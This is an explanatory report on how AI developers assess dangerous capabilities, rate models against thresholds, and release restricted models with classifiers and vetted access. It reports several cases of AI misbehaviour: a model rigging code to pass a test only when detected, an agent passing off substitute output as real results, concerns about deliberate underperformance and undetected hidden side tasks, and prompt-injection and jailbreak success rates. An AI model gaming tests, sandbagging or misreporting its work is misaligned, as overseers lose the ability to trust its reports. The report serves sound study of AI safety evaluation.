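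Despite these results, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. It considers good scores on the two newer tests necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model can design novel biological sequences. This is an important change from 2025, when a model's scores could at least show that it had not reached a threshold. Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower marks relevant to CB-2, so Anthropic had to rely on the observations of people who had worked with the model and noticed what it did badly.

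In the red-teaming exercises, experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists gave it a median of 2. Two of the three chemists rated its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the grade closest to the definition of CB-2.

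Reviewers found that the model was excellent at summarising research but rarely produced new ideas and tended to settle on the same design however they prompted it. It gave optimistic plans and reassured users about obstacles until somebody challenged it. It also made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users needed considerable expertise to notice these mistakes, so Anthropic thought the model could not yet replace an expert.

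One exercise produced contrary evidence. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' reports apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

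Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, which is close to what CB-2 describes. But the task was defensive and ended with a written strategy, whereas CB-2 covers the whole process through to deployment. The experts also spotted technical problems that the model had missed. Five teams are too few to establish whether the model has reached CB-2.

Anthropic holds its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It had already called the decision on the previous model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable, so Anthropic kept the broader restrictions on biological research that it had introduced for Mythos 5, even though the formal rating did not change. These restrictions reduce the harm that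 a mistaken rating could cause, unless somebody steals the weights.

### Google's early warnings

Google designed its early-warning tests to trigger an alert before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL). It adds a safety margin to account for the tests' limits. Google runs the full set of tests for the first public release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it repeats the risk assessment only if routine benchmarks show meaningful new abilities or a material improvement. Google DeepMind describes these tests as the core of a wider assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

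Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached no CCL but triggered the alert for cyberattacks. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's original set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The two results are more informative together than either is alone, because the model had little room left to improve on the original set and much more on the newer one. Google kept its cyber safeguards in place.

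The results on weapons are harder to interpret. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CCL, but later analysis satisfied the company that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some biology benchmarks but did not trigger the alert. Between the two models, Google revised its framework to focus on the additional harm expected in the real world, which it considers a better measure than capability alone.

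The new method may well be better. Experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time, and that its answers lacked the detail that attackers with few resources would need. But the newer, generally stronger model did not trigger an alert that the older one had, and Google's published results don't show how much of this change came from the new method rather than the model itself. Google kept safeguards against these weapons as a precaution, which reduced the practical effect of the change.

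Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers a model that Google initially withheld from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. Some components were becoming automated, but humans were still involved. The weapons risk assessment also separately covers whether the model recognises tests and whether it deliberately underperforms on them.

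### How tests stop working

The most common failure is saturation, when models score so highly that a test can no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. On the image-based virology test in the table above, for example, the score to beat is the experts' average of 22.1%, which Sonnet 3.7 had passed before Opus 4 existed. SecureBio later recorded 52% for an unreleased OpenAI model, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. When Anthropic updated its own version of the test in 2026, Mythos 5 moved from just behind another Claude model, Opus 5, to just ahead of it, so differences that small are evidently weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

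Companies usually respond to saturation by retiring the test. In 2025, Anthropic used a programming task to help rule out the ability to do two to eight hours of software work. The pass mark was 20% of attempts, and Opus 4 succeeded in about 33%. Anthropic declared the task saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. That is fair if the task was too easy, but a company that drops each test once a model passes it needs a harder replacement ready, or it will gradually lose the ability to detect when a model crosses a threshold.

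A test can also give a false result if its answers are public. Some of the computational biology tasks Anthropic used for Opus 4 had answers in the scientific literature, so a model could score well by remembering or looking them up instead of doing the original analysis the tasks were meant to measure. Testers noticed because they read the transcripts as well as the scores. Dyno's unpublished sequences avoided this problem.

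Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, unlike leaks, which make it look more capable. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported a few shortfalls. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and the policy had been unclear about how to record changes to provisional tests. Some tests also left out standard techniques that might have slightly raised the model's scores, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. The missing techniques are still the most worrying, because an underpowered test can make a model look safer than it is.

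Outside reviewers raised the same concern about Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but questions the RNA test. Anthropic had allowed the model one million tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes), worth about $50, and two hours of computing with its tools. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources. They asked Anthropic to raise the limit or publish how scores change as it rises, which would show whether the limit had held down the model's score.

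Removing a model's safeguards for a test, which produces a "helpful-only" version, can weaken the model. On one of the virology tasks in 2025, the finished Claude models did better than the helpful-only versions. In 2026, Anthropic suspected that some of the weaknesses its red-teamers reported were worse in the helpful-only version they had used than in the finished Mythos 5.1. It kept its conclusion because it saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, but it became slightly less confident. The helpful-only version also occasionally refused requests, which testers can easily mistake for inability.

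A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. This is a particular problem for rule-out testing, which treats failure as evidence of safety, because a model that fails on purpose may get the same score as one that can't do the task. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use and found no deliberate underperformance. However, the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which also makes the monitoring result somewhat less reassuring.

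Recognising a test can also raise a score. In one programming exercise, Opus 4 concluded that a test was wrong and wrote code that detected when that test was running and returned the expected error only then. The code passed without doing what the test was meant to check.

As automated tests become less informative, companies rely more on judgement. This shift has gone furthest in testing whether models can automate AI research. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher, and the company had a set of automated programming and research tasks to help show that a model hadn't reached it. In February 2026, it acknowledged that this was becoming harder to show. It didn't run the tasks on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

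Anthropic instead relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model. They did not think it was close to replacing staff, especially senior staff. The company also tracked a general index of capabilities and internal measures of its research speed, many of which it keeps secret. It found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, but said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests had saturated and there were early signs of acceleration. Daily use is a more realistic test than any benchmark, but the judges work for the company whose model is under review, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise.

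In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision that the next model had still not reached the research threshold. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at the company about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. He agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but thought such decisions came down to "vibes", and he wanted to know what result would have changed the rating.

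The numbers he quotes justify that complaint. In a new set of exercises, most participants said that without Mythos 5.2 they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a cutoff set in advance, a reader can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5 would have crossed the threshold, or whether the 15-day estimate should have counted for more.

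The lack of a fixed mark matters most when each model is only a little better than the last. In 2025, Anthropic declined to treat a creative biology test as strong evidence because gradual gains can hide when a model crosses a threshold. Yet its case on Mythos 5.1 relies heavily on the finding that the model had not significantly improved on the weaknesses of Mythos 5, a model the company was already unsure about. Several small improvements could add up to a large change even if none looked big enough on its own to change the rating.

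## Adding a new ability to a model whose level stays the same

Companies rate a model before releasing it, but they may later connect it to a web browser, let it run code, or train a new version to do something the old one couldn't. After each change, someone has to decide whether the old rating still applies. Anthropic faced that decision on 22 October 2024, when it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. It kept the model at ASL-2 and published its reasons.

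### Computer use and the case for ASL-2

A developer gives Claude access to software and a task, such as filling in a supplier form from a spreadsheet. Claude looks at a screenshot, counts how many pixels the cursor has to move, clicks or types, and looks at the next screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company trained Claude to do this on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. Its researchers were surprised by how quickly the model learned to use other software.

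The model was still bad at using a computer. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, it succeeded 14.9% of the time, compared with 70–75% for people and 7.7% for the next-best AI model. In one recorded demonstration, it abandoned a coding task and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park. It couldn't yet drag or zoom, and it missed brief notifications because it saw only still images.

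Anthropic's argument for releasing the ability had four steps:

1. Computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply the skills it already has. It does not fundamentally increase them.
2. An assessment against the threats in the Responsible Scaling Policy confirmed that the model remained at ASL-2.
3. The main concerns are therefore present-day harms, such as fraud and attacks on the agent itself.
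4. Future models will need stronger protections, and computer use might make their risks worse. It is probably better to introduce the ability now and deal with its problems "before the stakes are too high".

### Why easier use can matter to a threshold

The first step is plausible in the sense that a model doesn't gain any knowledge of virology by learning to move a cursor. But most thresholds describe what a model helps someone accomplish, not what it knows, and people can often accomplish more with an assistant that does the work than with one that only explains it.

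Some thresholds explicitly mention tools, including OpenAI's Critical thresholds for cybersecurity and biology. Better tools could therefore cause a system to meet such a threshold even if nobody retrained the model.

Anthropic did consider this possibility. In Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the release, the company looked at three kinds of threat:

- **Weapons:** Computer use alone was unlikely to increase extreme risks much unless the model also did well on tests of knowledge and skills.
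- **Cyberattacks:** Existing tools could already do most of what computer use offered. It might help a novice run attack scripts, but anyone who needed that much help probably lacked the other knowledge required for an extreme attack.
- **Autonomy:** Anthropic tested for this with programming tasks, and a model doesn't need to see a screen or click a mouse in order to program.

These are arguments rather than experiments, and Anthropic called them preliminary. The company also tested the upgraded model's knowledge of weapons, its hacking and its programming, and found improvement in all three but nothing that required ASL-3. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested the model before release, and METR made its own assessment. However, the addendum describes no test in which the model used a computer to pursue one of these threats. The arguments were probably enough anyway, because the model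 failed about 85% of ordinary computer tasks.

The safeguards for the model's current level would not stay sufficient for long. The arguments about weapons and cyberattacks both depend on the model lacking dangerous knowledge. Once a model can both supply that knowledge and carry out the attack, the user's ignorance offers much less protection.

The measured level of ability also depended on how the model was tested. When Anthropic improved the prompt and allowed 50 steps per task instead of 15, the same model's OSWorld score rose from 14.9% to 22%. On tasks with professional software, it rose from 24.5% to 40.8%. Anthropic had limited its conclusion to "this level of capability", but a user with a better prompt and more steps could get noticeably better results.

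### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI reached a different decision nine months later. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, could research a question across many websites, operate a visual browser, run code, and connect to a user's files. OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product with that rating.

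OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its previous models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several improvements could together push a model over it, even if each looked minor. Comparing each model only with the one before it could miss this cumulative effect.

SecureBio's tests give some idea of what the tools added. Its staff compared o3, an earlier OpenAI model, with a version of the agent that lacked the usual refusals. They gave the agent 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed, and it failed them too. They also chose ten advanced biology questions that required a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

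SecureBio concluded that the agent performed at roughly o3's level except on tasks that benefited from finding and combining many sources. On those tasks, SecureBio saw some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. But ten questions is a small sample, and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 typically got wrong, which favored any other model in the comparison.

The agent also partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen by evading an established control, and it got past an error that had often stopped earlier models. But when it could not install a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results. Seven outside experts found it close to a specialist at answering questions but weaker at carrying out tasks. OpenAI saw little or no improvement over o3 in cybersecurity and AI research, and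 did not rate the agent High in either.

Web access also made the agent harder to test, because it could look up answers it was supposed to work out. For some tests, OpenAI therefore plotted only results without browsing. That makes sense for measuring how well a model reasons. But when a threshold concerns what a novice can achieve, successful searching is part of the danger, because an answer the assistant finds in an obscure paper can help a novice make a pathogen just as much as one it works out itself.

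The underlying model, and not just the tools, seems to have moved OpenAI's system across the threshold. The agent ran on a new model related to o3, not on o3 itself. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it also treated its next major model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology and chemistry, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". The models were evidently near the threshold already, and the ability to search and act probably made it harder to argue that the agent was below it. Anthropic's 2024 model was weaker, so the same kind of ability mattered less.

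### Rating a model or rating a system

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to treat safety as a property of a model. They point out that a phishing email looks like any other email. The malicious part is the web page it links to or the file attached to it, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The best defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, are therefore outside the model.

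They make a similar point about biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping. They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and to attacks on the model.

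Safety engineers have long assessed systems for the specific conditions in which they will be used. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety and give the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads and speed limits. Safety work on frontier AI is typically "upstream", dealing with concerns that apply whatever the product, such as whether a model could evade human control.

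Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. Cullen finds blanket statements that exclude either kind unhelpful.

Cullen's position fits safety levels better. A developer can't foresee every product its customers will build, and anyone who steals the weights can add any tools they like. Developers therefore benefit from knowing the most that anyone could do with a model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want red teaming to give early warning of what attackers could do with the best models, which is close to the purpose of a threshold.

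ChatGPT agent also weakens one of their examples. They wrote that the real question about biological weapons was whether AI could help someone get a laboratory, materials and equipment, rather than information. The agent partly succeeded in obtaining a pathogen, which suggests that tools had begun to bring models closer to providing that kind of help.

They are right, however, that a model's rating can't show whether a particular product is safe. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with different safeguards and different users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

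A sensible approach is to rate the model in the most capable setup that anyone is likely to build, and then judge the remaining risk of each product separately. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework largely does this. OpenAI says its testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available "scaffolds" (software that helps a model plan and use tools). If they do this well, a new product feature should rarely change the capability rating, because the testers have already given the model something at least as powerful. But scaffolds keep improving, so OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it eventually has to test again.

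### When a company has to rate a changed system again

Some of the companies' rules depend on how much a model has improved or how much time has passed, and others depend on what has changed in the product. "Effective compute" in the table combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods.

| Policy | What calls for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, and a check every three months for better fine-tuning and tools |
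| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning (both stated as aims) |
| Google, recent practice | Meaningful new abilities or a material improvement on routine benchmarks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report covers |

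Anthropic released computer use a week after introducing its October 2024 rules. According to the addendum, the upgraded model did not trigger the full set of evaluations in those rules, but Anthropic ran extensive tests anyway. Its reasoning about computer use therefore went beyond what the policy strictly required.

A trigger based on training compute is easy to check but misses changes that need no extra training. A company could connect an old model to customers' bank accounts without training it further. A regular check would eventually find the change, but perhaps not until months after the launch.

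More recently, Anthropic has relied on comparisons with models it has already assessed. In its July 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Such comparisons save a lot of duplicated work, but they could miss a model that is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

OpenAI's rule deals most directly with new features. It covers significant changes to how the company deploys an existing model if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Such changes include allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights or adding "significant new features". The rule also covers agents used only inside OpenAI if they substantially extend what AI can do, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

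Under this wording, OpenAI would at least have had to ask whether a feature like computer use required a new assessment. But the rule is slightly circular, because staff must judge whether the old tests no longer apply because of a feature before they have tested that feature.

OpenAI rates some updates separately. In August 2026, it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, but kept the July versions in its coding and work products. It published a new system card that distinguished the versions by month, and it treated the August versions as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

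In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also commits to updating its risk report for a model covered by the EU's AI Act if further training or new integrations materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Every six months, it decides whether the reports for its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model.

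Google's current approach would catch a new ability only if one of its routine benchmarks measured it. A suitable benchmark for computer use, OSWorld, already existed. The company would depend on somebody noticing an ability that nobody had thought to measure.

### Did the early release teach its lessons in time?

Anthropic expected computer use to lead to familiar kinds of misuse. Its launch announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), mentioned spam, misinformation and fraud. Its red-teamers added mass account creation, evasion of age checks and abusive form filling, though they thought none of these was imminent. The American elections were two weeks away, so Anthropic built systems to steer Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

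Prompt injection was the problem that lasted. An attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them instead of the user's. An ordinary chatbot may then give a bad answer, but an agent that can click and type might send the attacker the user's private files.

In October 2024, Anthropic trained the model to resist such attacks and advised developers to take precautions, such as running Claude on a separate virtual machine, keeping sensitive data away from it, restricting the websites it could visit, and having a person supervise sensitive tasks. The addendum gives no success rate for attacks on computer use, so there is no baseline for later results. The tests since then also differ too much to show a trend.

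| Date | System | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Irrelevant instructions in a visual browser | 5% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Attempts to make it fetch and leak private data | 33% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
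| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

OpenAI's 2025 figures cover only the agent's underlying model, not the product's further protections, such as filters and requests for the user's confirmation. Even so, progress was uneven. The agent resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak data, whereas a version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, had resisted 75%.

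In the February 2026 results, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card, the same model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but was often vulnerable when it worked through a graphical interface, as computer use had enabled it to do. Without safeguards, the attack success rate in the graphical interface rose from 17.8% on a single attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

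By the summer, the results were much better. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and in July Opus 5 did slightly better. The Decoder reported that the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test after 15 attempts had fallen from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and that no attack had worked in the 129 browser scenarios. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

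A score of zero doesn't mean the problem is solved. If one real attack in a hundred succeeded, a test of 129 independent attacks would find no successes about a quarter of the time. The browser result covers Anthropic's own software, not every product that developers build with the model. OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

The timing counts against the strongest version of Anthropic's argument. The company released its first model under ASL-3 in May 2025, seven months after it introduced computer use. Nine months after that, attackers given enough attempts could still defeat the safeguards in a graphical interface more than half the time. The near-zero browser results came 21 months after the release of computer use. Anthropic did learn these lessons, but the stakes had risen well before then, and stronger models inherited both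 the ability and much of its weakness.

A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. The first system was too clumsy to do much damage, so developers had time to learn to restrict what an agent could access. If Anthropic had waited, it would have introduced the ability in a more capable model while knowing less about how people used and attacked it. It might have learned many of the same lessons from a small group of vetted testers, but it would have learned less about what ordinary developers do with an agent.

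An attacker who takes over someone's agent through prompt injection can try to use whatever access that person has given it. If the victim is a biologist or security researcher whom the company has approved for a less restricted model, the attacker may also be able to use that model without being vetted.

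## Releasing a model that has crossed a threshold

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models they had rated as dangerous, using broadly the same approach. The public gets the model with heavy safeguards, vetted users can apply for access with fewer restrictions, and the developer secures the weights so that nobody can run the model without the company's rules.

Vetting users matters most in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. A hospital's security team that finds a flaw in its software may have to exploit it to learn how serious it is. A filter relies mainly on the request, which could equally have come from a criminal. Vetting through a trusted access programme adds evidence about who is asking. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced that the company would soon start such a programme, and argued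 that neither vetting users nor restricting knowledge would be enough alone.

Filters and account checks can't stop someone who steals the weights. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypts saved copies of Astra, limits who can access them and restricts outgoing network traffic. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it capped the speed at which data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the files are so large, copying them at that speed should take long enough for staff to notice.

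### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the public. The system card attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

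Anthropic offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, which could use the model to look for flaws in their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Amazon's cloud business also sold access, but only to organisations on an initial list. Priority went to companies that much of the internet depends on and to maintainers of open-source software, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

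Willison, a software developer, thought the restriction was necessary because the whole industry needed time to prepare. The benefit of such a head start depends on whether defenders can fix flaws and get the fixes onto people's computers before attackers with a similar model exploit the flaws. Organisations that weren't on the list benefited only if they used software that somebody on the list had repaired.

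### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone with the full set of safeguards. The Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but had its cyber safeguards lifted.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check whether each request to Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. They also look for distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers to train its own. If a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user sees a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 could not reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests.

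Anthropic considers an answer from Opus 4.8 far better for the user than a refusal. Falling back to that model makes a false alarm less disruptive, so the company could use very broad filters. The cyber classifiers covered offensive work in general as well as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough. Mythos 5 had beaten specialised software on the virus-shell test, as version 5.1 later did. The skill being tested is useful for gene therapy but could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8.

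The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average across all users. Most of those users have little reason to ask about viruses or software flaws, but a molecular biologist could have triggered the fallback every day.

Anthropic had also built a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. In a narrow set of cases, it would have altered the request or steered the model without telling the user. Many people objected. Within two days, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that users would always see when Opus 4.8 had taken over, and it noted the revision in the system card's changelog. The objection was fair, because a researcher who doesn't know that the system has weakened an answer may blame the experiment instead.

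Anthropic planned a separate Mythos programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber ones. Vetted biologists and vetted security engineers would therefore use the same weights, but each group would be blocked from some tasks the other could do.

### What the filters cost legitimate users

Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, on the blog thezvi, that users should compare Fable with Opus, since they were never going to get Mythos. Without the filters, Anthropic would not have released Fable, and users would have had Opus 100% of the time instead of roughly 5%. This is a good defence of releasing Fable with crude filters, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave them crude, because a more precise filter would help legitimate users without helping attackers.

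Later versions give some idea of how much the cyber classifiers lower performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) pointed to results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, but the classifiers sometimes triggered and passed the work to Opus 4.8, which did worse.

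The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors are independent, the 5.1-point difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But Anthropic attributes the gap to its safeguards, and says this test used an earlier, less precise version of them.

The filters have other drawbacks. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of business customers, to detect attacks spread over many requests. A company that handles medical or legal records may not be able to accept that.

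paddo also found a less obvious problem in Anthropic's own test results. In one set of attacks on Fable 5.1, the system passed 64% of requests to a weaker model, and every successful attack came from those requests. None of the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself led to a successful attack. In a test of computer use, 21 of 29 successful attacks involved a fallback model. The classifiers pick out the most suspicious requests and hand them to a model that is easier to fool.

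The fallback to Opus 4.8 protects the public from misuse of Fable better than it protects Fable's own users from prompt injection. A criminal who tricks Opus 4.8 into helping with an attack gets only what Opus 4.8 can do, which limits the damage. But in a prompt injection the victim is the user, whose files and accounts the agent can already reach, so a weaker model can leak a password just as well as a strong one.

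### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described an update that narrowed the filters and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting Fable 5 answer everyday questions about health and education.

In *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September, Anthropic loosened the cyber filters as well. Fable 5.1 was allowed to look for flaws in source code, but the system still redirected requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests (authorised break-ins) or scan compiled programs. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Research questions in the life sciences still went to an Opus model.

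| | Fable 5 (June) | Fable 5.1 (September) | Fable 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answers flagged cyber requests | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Model that answers flagged biology requests | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Who can use the matching Mythos model | Glasswing partners, with biologists to follow | A set of vetted US organisations | Applicants who pass one of two verification programmes |
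| Storage of business customers' data | 30 days | 30 days, with exemptions for eligible customers | 30 days, with exemptions for eligible customers |

The two programmes in the last column are the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic developed the second with the US government. Anthropic is also building a system that stores the monitored data on the customer's infrastructure, which should remove much of the objection to the 30-day rule.

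A restricted ability can spread to other models within months. *Claude Fable 5.2* compares Anthropic's models on three tests of cybersecurity and protein design. Anthropic had reserved one of them, Mythos 5.1, for vetted organisations. Opus 5.5 is less expensive and generally available with safeguards, and it beat Mythos 5.1 on all three tests when Anthropic switched those safeguards off. On the test of rediscovering known software flaws, for example, it scored 81.3% against 78.3%. This may be why Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 instead of the newer Opus 5.5.

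### OpenAI's warning about Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August, but under a published threshold. On the night of 6 August, its staff concluded from new tests that they could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development, and the company announced this the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

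OpenAI began tightening its protections before it had a final answer. It moved work on Astra into isolated environments with limited network access, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. It stopped any internal work that didn't yet meet the new rules, and later disclosed that it had also paused some training.

On 1 September, OpenAI determined that Astra met the threshold, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI could move this quickly because it had treated earlier models as High in cybersecurity since February, so it already had most of the safeguards in some form.

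### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI first used ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting. The score may overstate its ability, because the flaws were old enough that its training data could have described them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that.

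To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These two are better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra can't have memorised them.

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra widely used, well-protected software and told it to find a way in. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, although the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On an operating system, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control within 12 hours. These results fit the part of the definition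 that requires a model to work without human intervention.

The security company Irregular found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the company's own experts described success against two, which on a strict reading may fall short of "many". A model can also meet the definition by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal, and the browser result arguably comes close to that. The rating is therefore not proven, but OpenAI chose the safer option. Rating the model too high would mean unnecessary interruptions for some customers, which is less serious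 than having weaker protections on a model that can break into a current browser on its own.

### The safeguards and the launch

Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks (a technique called jailbreaking), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI ran the test without its production filters, so the figures measure only the models' own refusals.

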